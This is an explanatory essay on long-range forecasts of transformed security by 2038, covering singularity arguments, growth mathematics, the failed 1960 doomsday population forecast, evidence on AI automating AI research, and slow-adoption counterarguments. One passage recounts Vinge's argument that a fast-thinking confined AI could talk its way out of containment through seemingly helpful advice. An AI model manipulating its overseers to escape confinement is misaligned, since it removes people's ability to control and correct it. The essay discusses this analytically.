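# Will security be transformed by 2038? Long-range forecasts, their track record and base rates

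## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Security is the work of protecting people, computers and states from those who would harm them. It includes computer security, which deals with machines, networks and data, and military or international security, which deals with weapons, armies and relations between states. Both depend on controls, such as passwords, encryption schemes, radar lines and the threat of retaliation. Controls sometimes stop working for good, as city walls did once armies had cannon. People who plan decades ahead want to know whether and when this will happen to today's controls.

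In *On security singularities*, the Delft security researcher Wolter Pieters (2018) asked whether singularities or tipping points would have appeared by 2038 and changed what people take security to mean, or whether these notions are "useless forms of speculation" that distract from the day-to-day practice of keeping systems safe. Pieters began with the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which a new form of intelligence automates technical progress, and which could threaten humanity's existence if adversaries are involved. Pieters then turned to a more modest idea, thresholds past which a system behaves in a qualitatively different way, so that existing controls become obsolete and the system moves toward a new balance, if one exists.

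Pieters described examples of such developments by their acceleration mechanism, a feedback by which a development speeds up its own growth, and their discontinuity, a jump well beyond the previous trend. Pieters concluded that a broad discussion of many possible security singularities, together with general strategies for adapting to them, is more useful than a focus on one big one. This is advice about what to discuss, and someone could accept it whether they think a great change by 2038 is nearly certain or nearly impossible.

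The organisers of the New Security Paradigms Workshop (2018) also chose that year for their theme, "Security in 2038". The workshop is a small, invitation-only meeting on computer security, and Pieters co-chaired its programme committee. The organisers suggested that authors write as if for the 2038 edition, citing work that did not yet exist, and they were open to satire and science fiction. They started from the premise that every advance in security brings new failures. Automatic software updates, for instance, also give attackers a way to deliver malicious ones.

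Anantharaman, Brady and seven colleagues took them at their word in *Going Dark*, a post-mortem of an invented North American blackout that leaves some 300 million people without power from 29 March to 6 April 2038. Engineers have proved mathematically that the grid's new communication protocol is free of one kind of bug, and everybody takes the proof to mean that the protocol is safe. An attacker gets in through another kind. The operators switch to the old backup system, which the attacker then brings down through a weakness that specialists have known about for years. The remedy is a small check, in an eight-line parser, that a message's length matches its stated length. Although the blackout costs at least $80 billion, it leaves the principles of defence unchanged and so is not a threshold of the sort Pieters described, because a known method, properly applied, would have kept the attacker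 out.

In New York in September 2017, RAND, an American policy research organisation, put a similar question to nineteen people from various professions, with 2040 as the end date. (RAND's *Security 2040* (2018) describes further workshops, on subjects from AI and nuclear security to 3D printing.) *Discontinuities and Distractions* (Hoehn, Parasiliti and colleagues, 2018) reports the results and defines discontinuities as "black swans", developments that people thought impossible and so never considered, but that changed history. The participants then named several for the years ahead, including AI displacing much of the labour force and climate change setting off mass migration. None of these fits the definition, because the participants had already considered them. Forecasters can't use a definition that rests on surprise, because it only works in hindsight. Measuring a discontinuity as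 a jump from the earlier trend avoids this problem, because anyone can write down the trend in advance.

### Singularities, tipping points and jumps

"Singularity" has had several meanings. In *Determinism and Free Will* (1873), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described cases where a tiny push has a huge effect, such as a rock loosened by frost and balanced on a "singular point" of a mountainside, a spark that kindles a forest, and a little word that starts a war. Mathematicians use a stricter definition, a point where an expression stops being well-behaved, as 1/x does at zero. Physicists apply this to black holes, where gravity approaches infinity and the usual laws break down.

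The science fiction author Vernor Vinge extended the word "singularity" to technology in 1993, as the philosopher John Danaher recounts in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are we heading towards a singularity of crime?* (2016). Vinge meant the moment when people create an AI more intelligent than themselves, after which nobody can foresee what happens. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later extrapolated the growth of computing power and predicted that the singularity would come in 2045. He also expected people to merge with machines, which Eden Study treats as a separate hypothesis from runaway self-improvement by software.

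Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, divides any claim of this kind into three parts: a quantity, a period of accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. The second part is the most demanding. In exponential growth, a quantity *x* grows in proportion to its size, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*. At 2 per cent a year, it takes almost 350 years to multiply a thousandfold; if it doubles every two years, it takes twenty, the span from 2018 to 2038. Hyperbolic growth is faster still because the percentage growth rate itself rises with size. For example, if d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², the solution *x* = 1/(*k*(*T* − *t*)) becomes infinite at a definite date *T*. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Thorstad cites, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and would become infinite at 18 months.

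Hyperbolic growth curves deserve some suspicion. A well-known model from 1960, which Thorstad also discusses, fitted a hyperbola to world population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and by 2019 the United Nations expected the total to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Questions about security don't require anything to become infinite, so it is enough to define a singularity as a point at which self-reinforcing growth makes a system behave in a new way.

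Danaher applied the idea to crime, following a remark by the writer Marc Goodman. In 1963 a gang of fifteen robbed a British mail train of £2.6 million, about £46 million in 2016 money. Fifty years later, criminals used malware written by a seventeen-year-old to steal the data of more than 110 million customers of the American retailer Target without leaving home, at an estimated total cost of over $350 million. As more devices go online, each theft can reach more victims, and a person's lifetime chance of becoming a victim approaches certainty. Danaher drew this as a pair of rising curves but admitted that they weren't based on data, and wasn't sure that the parallel with the technological singularity held. Target promised to spend $100 million on better security, but Danaher doubted that the breach had put people off shopping there, and people may get used to a constant threat.

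Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023) uses a definition from climate and social research in which a tipping point occurs when change in part of a system becomes self-perpetuating beyond a threshold, with substantial and widespread effects that are frequently abrupt and often irreversible. It doesn't require a long period of growth beforehand. For example, people have little reason to switch to an encrypted messaging app while only a few of their friends use it. Once most of their friends have switched, not using the app becomes inconvenient, and each new user gives the rest more reason to join. One more user near the threshold can therefore have a larger effect than a thousand users far below it.

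Acceleration and discontinuity can occur separately, so it helps to have both of Pieters's features. Suppose that guessing a certain password takes a thousand days on a 2018 computer, and that computers double in speed every two years. By 2038 guessing it takes about a day, so the password has stopped giving protection even though no single year departed from the trend. Now suppose instead that computers don't get faster, but a mathematician publishes a shortcut that cuts the thousand days to an afternoon. This is a discontinuity without feedback. A forecaster who extends trends has a fair chance of predicting the first change but little chance of predicting the second.

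### Terms for judging a forecast

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If burglars broke into 6 of a country's 300 museums last year, the base rate is 2 per cent, and a curator with no other information should start from there. The 300 museums are the reference class, the set of past cases from which the base rate comes. A different reference class can give a very different base rate. Suppose 20 of the museums display gold and burglars broke into 3 of those. A curator at one of the 20 would get a base rate of 15 per cent from this smaller class, instead of 2 per cent from all 300. Choosing a reference class is much harder for security as a whole, because historians have to decide which inventions, wars and broken ciphers resemble the change in question before they can count anything.

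The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not already happened. Suppose 100 museums install the same alarm, and burglars defeat 10 of the alarms in the first year and 9 of the remaining 90 in the second. Fewer alarms failed in the second year, but the hazard rate was 10 per cent in both. Over the two years, 19 per cent of the alarms failed, slightly less than the 20 per cent obtained by adding the yearly rates.

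Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70 per cent chance, about seventy of them should happen. A single prediction about 2038 can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, so any judgement has to come from other forecasts, preferably ones with a similar horizon (the time between making a forecast and the date it is about). Forecasts can also be well calibrated without being useful. A weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

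### Three levels of change

"Will security be transformed by 2038?" is too vague for any of these tools. Starting from Pieters's remark about obsolete controls, we can define a transformative security change as one after which the controls that used to protect people, systems or states no longer work and must be replaced. Three different things can happen on the way to such a change: someone shows that a thing can be done (capability shown), many people do it (use at scale), and the old defences fail (controls overturned). Forecasters often mean one of these while their readers think they mean another.

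In a hypothetical town, every front door has the same make of lock. In 2018 a locksmith predicts, "By 2038 this lock will be finished." In 2025 a student at a trade fair opens one in ten seconds with a machine the size of a refrigerator. The capability now exists, and journalists write that no home is safe, although no burglar owns such a machine or could carry one to a house. By 2031 market stalls sell a pocket version, and the capability is in use at scale, with burglars using it in a third of all break-ins.

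The manufacturer might then post every household a cheap metal collar that jams the device. Break-ins would fall back to their old level, and the lock would still be on every door in 2038. Or perhaps no collar works, insurers refuse to cover houses with the lock, and the whole town changes to a different kind of bolt. The controls have been overturned only in the second case. The student and the burglars did the same things in both cases, so someone who had forecast their actions perfectly would still not know whether the lock would stay in use.

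A forecast's timing can also be right for one level and wrong for another. Someone might open this lock without a key by 2030, as predicted, while a forecast that burglars will commonly do so by 2030 turns out wrong by a year. The levels also don't have to arrive in order. A careful bank might see the demonstration at the trade fair and replace its locks the next morning, before any thefts.

The locksmith could have made a checkable forecast: "By the end of 2038, at least half the houses in town will have replaced this lock because it no longer keeps burglars out." This specifies the control, the share of people affected, the reason and the date. A forecaster could reasonably give 90 per cent to the demonstration, 50 per cent to widespread burglary with the device and 15 per cent to the replacement, without contradiction. It would be a mistake to quote the 90 per cent as the chance that the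 lock is finished. That mistake is easy to make with cyberattacks or new weapons, because demonstrations make the news and replacements take years.

At the end of 2026, about twelve of Pieters's twenty years remain. Forecasting is easier then than it was in 2018, because the events of the first eight years are known and only the chance of a transformation in the remaining years is uncertain.

Those who expect a sharp change think that progress in AI will speed up further progress. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed this idea in the 1960s, and Vinge, Kurzweil and Bostrom later took it up, although Kurzweil's date of 2045 is seven years after 2038. Pieters's preference for many possible singularities suggests instead that change will come as several smaller thresholds, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that AI will spread slowly, as ordinary technologies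 do. Others hold that nobody can forecast such a date. They can cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades collecting experts' political predictions and distrusts any that reach ten years ahead.

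## The case for a sharp change driven by self-accelerating progress

In 1965 I. J. Good, a codebreaker in the Second World War, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and people would soon fall far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

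Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultra-intelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. He also thought it urgent, writing that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). The date was wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on it. A more serious problem is that each improvement might be much harder to find than the one before. Machines would then keep designing better machines, but more and more slowly. An explosion requires each gain in ability to outpace the growing difficulty of finding the next one, and Good gave no reason to expect that.

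Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He saw four ways it could happen: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", people working so closely with computers that together they count as superhuman, and biological improvements to the brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades.

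Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that the change would be fast. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try out ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that runs such simulations at much higher speeds would outpace people in the same way. If he was wrong, Vinge expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because engineers couldn't automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Processor clock speeds did stall around 2005, but chipmakers put more processors on each chip and total computing power kept growing.

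Ray Kurzweil relied on longer trends. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted how much computing power a dollar had bought since about 1900. He found that the amount kept growing as hardware changed from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He explained this with a "law of accelerating returns", by which people use each generation of tools to build the next one sooner. He expected human-level AI in 2029, and thought that by 2045 the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

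The most detailed recent account is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI models mainly to do AI research. At first the models speed up the search for better algorithms by about 50%. By September 2027, hundreds of thousands of copies of a later model do a year's worth of that search every week, even though they have to wait for computer time to run their experiments. The scenario applies Good's argument to many copies of a model instead of a single machine. No single copy has to be a genius, because the company can easily make more copies and run them around the clock.

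### How growth can become infinite on a date

All these accounts describe a quantity whose growth depends on its own size, but the details of that dependence matter a great deal. Let *x* be the level of a technology, *t* the time in years and *x*₀ the level at the start. Between exponential growth, d*x*/d*t* = *ax*, and the hyperbolic kind, with *x*² in place of *x*, lies a whole family of curves:

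d*x*/d*t* = *a*·*x*^(1+*e*), where *e* is a small positive number.

Dividing both sides by *x*^(1+*e*) and integrating from the start gives

*x*₀^(−*e*) − *x*^(−*e*) = *e*·*a*·*t*.

As *x* grows, *x*^(−*e*) shrinks towards zero. It reaches zero, and *x* becomes infinite, at

*T* = 1/(*e*·*a*·*x*₀^*e*).

Suppose *x* is 1 at the start of 2018 and is growing at a rate that would double it every two years, so *a* is about 0.347. The results for different values of *e* follow.

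| *e* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | *x* at the start of 2038 | *x* becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | equally long | 1,024 | never |
| 0.05 | 3% shorter | about 5,000 | 2075 |
| 0.10 | 7% shorter | about 135,000 | late 2046 |
| 0.15 | 10% shorter | no value | early 2037 |
| 1 | half as long | no value | late 2020 |

If each doubling is 10 per cent shorter than the last rather than 7 per cent, the date moves almost ten years earlier, from after 2038 to before it. Nobody could measure so small a difference from a handful of noisy doublings. Someone can therefore be right that progress accelerates itself without knowing whether the sharp part of the curve comes before 2038.

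The equation must stop being accurate before *T*, but believers in a singularity only need it to hold long enough for a great deal to change in a short time.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast from such a curve, now expired, is the 1960 prediction that the population would become infinite. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published it in *Science* as *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. The historian Alan MacEachern writes in *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) that scientists gave the article careful and sustained attention because its research and mathematics seemed sound.

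Von Foerster and his colleagues started from a difference between people and other animals. When fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply, they compete for food and their growth slows. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at feeding itself and keeping its members alive. If so, the growth rate should rise with the size of the population. They collected 24 estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ, and fitted

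*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. This is the finite-time equation with *e* close to 1, so each doubling takes about half of the time that is left. The typical error was only 7 per cent. The three also calculated that Napoleon, with the formula and the evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 30 years.

The fitted date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The .87 in the date corresponds to mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke.

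The forecast did well for about three decades, but it began to fail around 1993, and the gap then widened quickly. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that by the formula the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The formula gives nearly 600 billion people for 26 July 2026, while Worldometer, which works from United Nations estimates, put the population that day at 8.3 billion. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects 8.2 billion for the same month. Even if the margin of error moves doomsday to the middle of 2032, the formula still gives about 30 billion people today.

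The formula stopped fitting because people had fewer children. Population growth peaked at 2.3 per cent in 1963, three years after the article, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. By 2020 it had fallen below 1 per cent, when the formula implied 14 per cent. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly. According to Gibbs, Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have smaller families. The 1960 article did discuss birth control as a policy that governments might adopt to avert the disaster, but the formula had no term for it.

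The population growth rate began to fall in 1963, but the total population stayed close to the forecast curve until about 1993. For thirty years, the forecast looked accurate to anyone who checked it against the total, although the feedback behind it had already stopped working. A curve of computing power or AI test scores could mislead in the same way. It is safer to check the mechanism itself, in this case whether larger and richer populations were still having more children.

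Some believers in a singularity draw the opposite lesson from this story. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the old feedback as a loop in which more people produced more technology, which in turn allowed more people. The loop broke when population growth slowed, because societies stopped turning their new wealth into new researchers. AI could restore it, since a company with money can buy chips and run more artificial researchers without waiting twenty years for children to grow up. If that is correct, von Foerster's curve failed because societies lacked a way to turn wealth directly into researchers, which engineers are now building. But this is a claim about what AI can do, and the curve's good fit to two thousand years of population figures isn't evidence for it.

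### What economists would expect to see

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked what an approaching singularity would look like in ordinary economic statistics. His answer depends on substitution, meaning how easily computers can replace everything else that goes into production. If they can do so easily, firms will buy more and more computing as it gets cheaper, the share of national income that goes to capital will rise towards 100 per cent, and growth will accelerate. If they can't, cheap computing will soon stop helping, because whatever computers don't provide will limit the economy.

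An orchestra shows the difficulty. Computers can sell its tickets, print its scores and plan its tours for almost nothing, but a forty-minute symphony still takes eighty musicians forty minutes. Nearly all the orchestra's spending then goes on musicians, so making computers another thousand times cheaper would barely reduce its costs.

Nordhaus turned this into a set of tests. For example, productivity growth should be speeding up, and capital should be taking a rising share of income and growing faster relative to output. Most of the tests came out negative on data from before the recent AI boom. The trends that were in the predicted direction were so slow that they would take about a century to reach the threshold.

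These tests are good evidence that no singularity was under way in the economy as a whole in the 2010s. They are weaker evidence about 2038 because, as the table shows, a curve close to *T* can go from unremarkable to extreme within a few years. National statistics would also miss a feedback loop inside a few AI companies that had not yet spread to the rest of the economy. But substitution matters inside those companies too. AI research needs ideas, code, computer time, data and somebody to decide what is worth trying, and if AI provides all but one of these cheaply, the remaining one limits how fast research can go.

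### AI that does AI research

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modeled this feedback in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, the capability of the best AI depends on how much companies spend on chips and how good researchers' algorithms are. More capable AI can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy and in research. This increases the money available for chips and speeds up the improvement of algorithms, and both make the next AI more capable.

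Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20 per cent of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them. The length of a takeoff depends mostly on how much more computing the second kind of AI requires than the first. Davidson's central guess was about 10,000 times as much, counting better algorithms as extra chips, which gave a takeoff of about three years. If the gap is tenfold, the takeoff is much shorter. Nobody has measured the gap, and Davidson relied on indirect evidence, such as differences in brain size and ability between animals.

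Good's argument lacks a number, usually written *r*, which is how many times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, so that research effort grows in step with the quality of the software. Growth then follows the finite-time equation, with *e* = 1 − 1/*r*. When *r* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before. When *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and when it is below 1, doublings take longer and longer even though AI does all the research.

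Ideas can get much harder to find while *r* stays well above 1. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020), which critics of the explosion often cite, found that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as it had four decades earlier, in the early 1970s. That is only about four doublings of research effort, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same period, which puts *r* for chips at around 5. However, better chip designs are no use until somebody builds a factory, which takes years.

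Software needs no factory, but the evidence on its returns is thinner. Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, with a middle value of 1.2. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last. At 0.4, each takes almost three times as long, and the explosion ends at once. Either outcome is plausible given this range.

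In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study first drafted mostly by language models, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) want independent researchers to stress-test takeoff models as harshly as climate models are tested. That seems right for a model whose conclusion depends heavily on two unknown numbers.

### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on software tasks lasting from a few seconds to many hours, then worked out the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. This length rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about an hour for the best model in early 2025. It doubled roughly every seven months over the whole period and roughly every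 four months towards the end.

Eleven months of growth from one hour gives about three hours at the slower pace and just under seven at the faster one. In February 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was more than ten hours. That exceeds both figures, but METR had few tasks that long, and its margin of error included the faster pace's figure. By the end of 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

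A self-accelerating process would shorten doubling times, but so would companies spending more on chips and staff each year, which they did. METR's figures can't separate the two effects. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can score, whereas much of research is working out what the task should be.

More direct evidence comes from inside the companies. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, 2026, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). Code contributed per engineer per day was over 45 times its 2024 level, and engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing than typing. Claude is clearly being used at scale, but code is an input to research, and a company that produces 45 times as much code doesn't necessarily make 45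 times as many discoveries. Some of the extra code may exist only because it has become so easy to write.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Even if the August share were half that, the rise over six months would be very fast.

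Nordhaus's point about substitution helps estimate how much automating a quarter of the work would speed up research. If the 26 per cent took no time and people did everything else at their old speed, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. The real effect in August could have been higher, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because AI-led work takes time and uses chips that others are waiting for. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few per cent, so a company could report steady progress in automation for years before its research sped up much.

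Sarma and colleagues consider how much AI speeds up AI research to be the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. They suggest that planners rethink their slower scenarios if AI substantially automates more than 50 per cent of that research. Anthropic's estimate for August is about half that share and covers only one company. Sarma and colleagues also point out that AI companies can measure this much better than outsiders can but have commercial reasons not to share their findings.

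*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a common objection from people who doubt the feedback, that AI can write code but lacks the judgement to choose a good experiment. The study gave models and 24 experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. Participants designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone so that only the quality of the choices differed. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each task, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

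This is the strongest of the three findings because it concerns the ingredient that seemed hardest to replace, and computer time for experiments is scarce. A model that needs less than half as many computing hours to learn the same thing is less limited by the shortage that slows the researchers in *AI 2027*. Eight tasks are still a small sample, though, and someone else chose them. Deciding which of a thousand questions a laboratory should study for a year is a different skill from investigating a given question well.

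To show that the loop has closed, a company would have to hold its staff and chips constant, let its latest model do the research, and find that the next improvement of the same size came sooner than the last. None of these figures comes from such an experiment. They show that AI now does much of the work in the loop and is quickly taking on more, as we would expect at this stage if Good's argument is right. But what happens after that will depend on the value of *r*, and we can infer little about it from these figures.

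### From faster AI to changed security

Even if AI starts to speed up its own development and improves enormously within a year or two, passwords, radar lines and nuclear deterrence would not necessarily stop working. Most writers on takeoff treat the step from rapid AI progress to transformed security as obvious. Sarma and colleagues are more careful and advise governments to base security measures on whether a new capability changes existing risks, such as the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security.

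Vinge did argue the point for one control, confinement. A person locked in a house by people who think a million times more slowly would have nineteen years to plan during a guard's ten-minute break. Sooner or later, Vinge thought, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. Many other controls also rely on attackers being slow. A company can take weeks to repair a software flaw because few people are able to find it and fewer have the time to exploit it. If skilled attention became almost unlimited, weeks would be far too long. But defenders would have it too, and could look for the flaws first. The argument therefore works only if defenders install repairs more slowly than attackers exploit the flaws. That is plausible for hospitals and power stations, but much less so for a large cloud company that can update all its machines overnight.

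A better argument concerns rivals and follows from the mathematics. Suppose two states are on the same curve, with one six months ahead. If military capability doubles every two years, the leader is always 19 per cent ahead, which the other side can tolerate indefinitely. On a finite-time curve with *e* = 1, the leader is only 5 per cent ahead when ten years remain. With one year remaining it is 50 per cent ahead, and with one month remaining it is seven times as capable, even though neither side has done anything differently. Deterrence depends on each side being able to hurt the other whatever the other does first, and a state that is suddenly seven times as capable might be able to find its rival's submarines or disable its command systems. Officials in *AI 2027* worry that a six-month lead in AI could be enough to leave an opponent helpless.

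The argument also explains why the rivals might not stop. Vinge thought each advance in automation brought such a compelling economic and military advantage that banning it would only ensure somebody else got there first. A government that expects the gap to widen soon has a strong reason to hurry, or to attack while it still can. Security could therefore change before anyone has built the decisive system, because states would act in anticipation of it.

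The case depends mostly on three assumptions. The first is that military capability closely follows AI capability, even though missiles and submarines take years to build. The second is that the leader turns its advantage into working weapons before AI progress levels off. The third is that the lead lasts, even though AI software is easy to copy. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model in February 2027, and the United States loses much of its lead.

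## The case for several smaller thresholds and slow adoption

The case for a sharp change rests on the assumption that one feedback loop, AI improving AI, will drive all the other changes. Pieters thought it was a mistake to watch for a single big event. Passwords, banknotes, border checks and nuclear deterrence protect different things from different people, so they can fail at different times and for unrelated reasons.

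Suppose each of ten such controls has a 15 per cent chance of being replaced by the end of 2038 because it no longer works. Each would probably survive, but if the ten fail independently, there is an 80 per cent chance that at least one is replaced and about a one in 700 chance that six or more are.

Now suppose that a single cause, such as runaway AI, either overturns all ten controls or leaves them all standing. Each control still has a 15 per cent chance of failing, but the chance that at least one fails drops to 15 per cent, and the chance that all ten fail rises to 15 per cent. People who expect a sharp change disagree with people who expect several small ones about how closely the failures are linked, though both groups could agree on the chance that each control fails.

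### What a singularity of crime would involve

Danaher's essay in Philosophical Disquisitions, which Pieters cites, describes a single threshold of this kind, in which connectivity accelerates. Banks and shops put their records on networked computers, then utilities connected the systems that control water and electricity, and household objects are following.

The number of possible crimes grows faster than the number of people in a network. In a village of 1,000 people who can rob only one another, there are about a million pairings of thief and victim. Connecting a thousand such villages multiplies the people by a thousand but the pairings by a million, to about a trillion. Danaher accepted that people have always been vulnerable and that the atomic bomb had already made enormous damage possible. He saw means and opportunity as the new element, because hackers share their tools online and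 anyone can, in theory, commit a crime against anyone else.

The ability to predict and control crime breaks down. The police investigating the 1963 train robbery had a place, a time and a gang that had to be there in person, and they arrested most of its members. Once everything is connected, Danaher suggested, it may become almost impossible to tell where a crime is happening or to stop it. Stronger defences help less than one might hope, because an attacker needs to find only one gap that the defender has missed. The number of possible gaps also keeps growing. The software for the Apollo moon missions had 145,000 lines of code, while Microsoft Office 2013 had 45 million, about 310 times as many.

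Danaher thought that if people don't get used to the threat, they might use the connected sensors to watch for crime, which would reduce their privacy and autonomy. The Target breach suggests another way the situation could stabilize. The thieves made up to $54 million by selling card data, and financial institutions spent around $200 million, nearly four times as much, cancelling and reissuing cards. Cancelling a card makes its stolen number worthless, so this response works even without perfect defenses. It wouldn't work for stolen medical records, which nobody can cancel.

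The idea has a serious gap as a forecast because Danaher did not specify the level of connectivity at which the change would occur. Nobody can tell whether it is still to come or happened years ago. Connectivity must also level off once everything is online, and he acknowledged that this kind of growth often does level off. The example makes it plausible that security has local thresholds, but it does not help date them.

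### Why a capable technology can spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) also predicts gradual change, but its reasons concern the users of a technology. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform a great deal. They think this will take decades because a technology passes through several stages, each with its own speed limit.

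Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, and people and firms decide whether to adopt them. Finally, the technology diffuses through society as firms reorganise and governments change laws. A breakthrough can shorten invention to weeks but does little to speed up diffusion.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Hospitals have good reason to be cautious. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, offered a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors far too many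 false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew.

Danger also slows learning. Self-driving cars improve through a loop much like the one the program AlphaZero used to learn chess, in which better software produces better data, which in turn improves the software. This took AlphaZero a few hours but took the cars more than two decades, because each round puts people on the road at risk.

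Narayanan and Kapoor describe the electric factory more fully than any other historical precedent, drawing on the economist Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity had little effect on productivity figures for nearly 40 years. Factories had been built around one big steam engine that drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners who only replaced the engine with electric power gained little. The gains came when they realised they could send electricity wherever they needed it, rearranged the whole building around the production line, and changed how they hired and trained workers.

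ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If AI followed the same timetable, 2038 would correspond to 1898, more than twenty years before the productivity gains. This is only one precedent, and someone could choose a different starting date. It also concerns productivity, which is not the same as safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. Their argument for slow adoption therefore covers hospitals, banks and power companies, but not armies. For military security, the case for gradual change has to depend on Pieters's argument alone.

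### How the argument has changed since 2025

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter AI as Normal Technology and used it to answer people who thought AI was already spreading at record speed. Their main point was that making a product available (deployment) is different from people taking it up (diffusion). OpenAI gave hundreds of millions of people access to its "thinking" models at once, but almost a year later fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but had only about 200 million a year after that. Similarly, an earlier survey found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. These figures are now old, and use has grown a lot since, so they are better evidence that headline user numbers are misleading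 than of how widely AI is used today.

In the same piece, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own better successors. They admitted in a footnote that their thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if someone achieved recursive self-improvement. They also expected that if they were wrong, they would be entirely wrong.

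Ten months later, Narayanan took the possibility more seriously. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, he said companies could achieve recursive self-improvement in the lab. He also said the framework holds "unless and until" some such discontinuity makes future impacts unlike past ones. But he didn't think success in the lab would transform the economy by itself. The slowest stage, in which organisations rebuild themselves around the technology, had not really started even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early.

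Narayanan's explanation was that coding and debugging had only been about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. Even instant coding would therefore make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. Repairing a security flaw is similar. AI may find the flaw and write the repair in minutes, but in a hospital, for example, somebody still has to test the repair on the machines that run a ward and pick a night to restart them.

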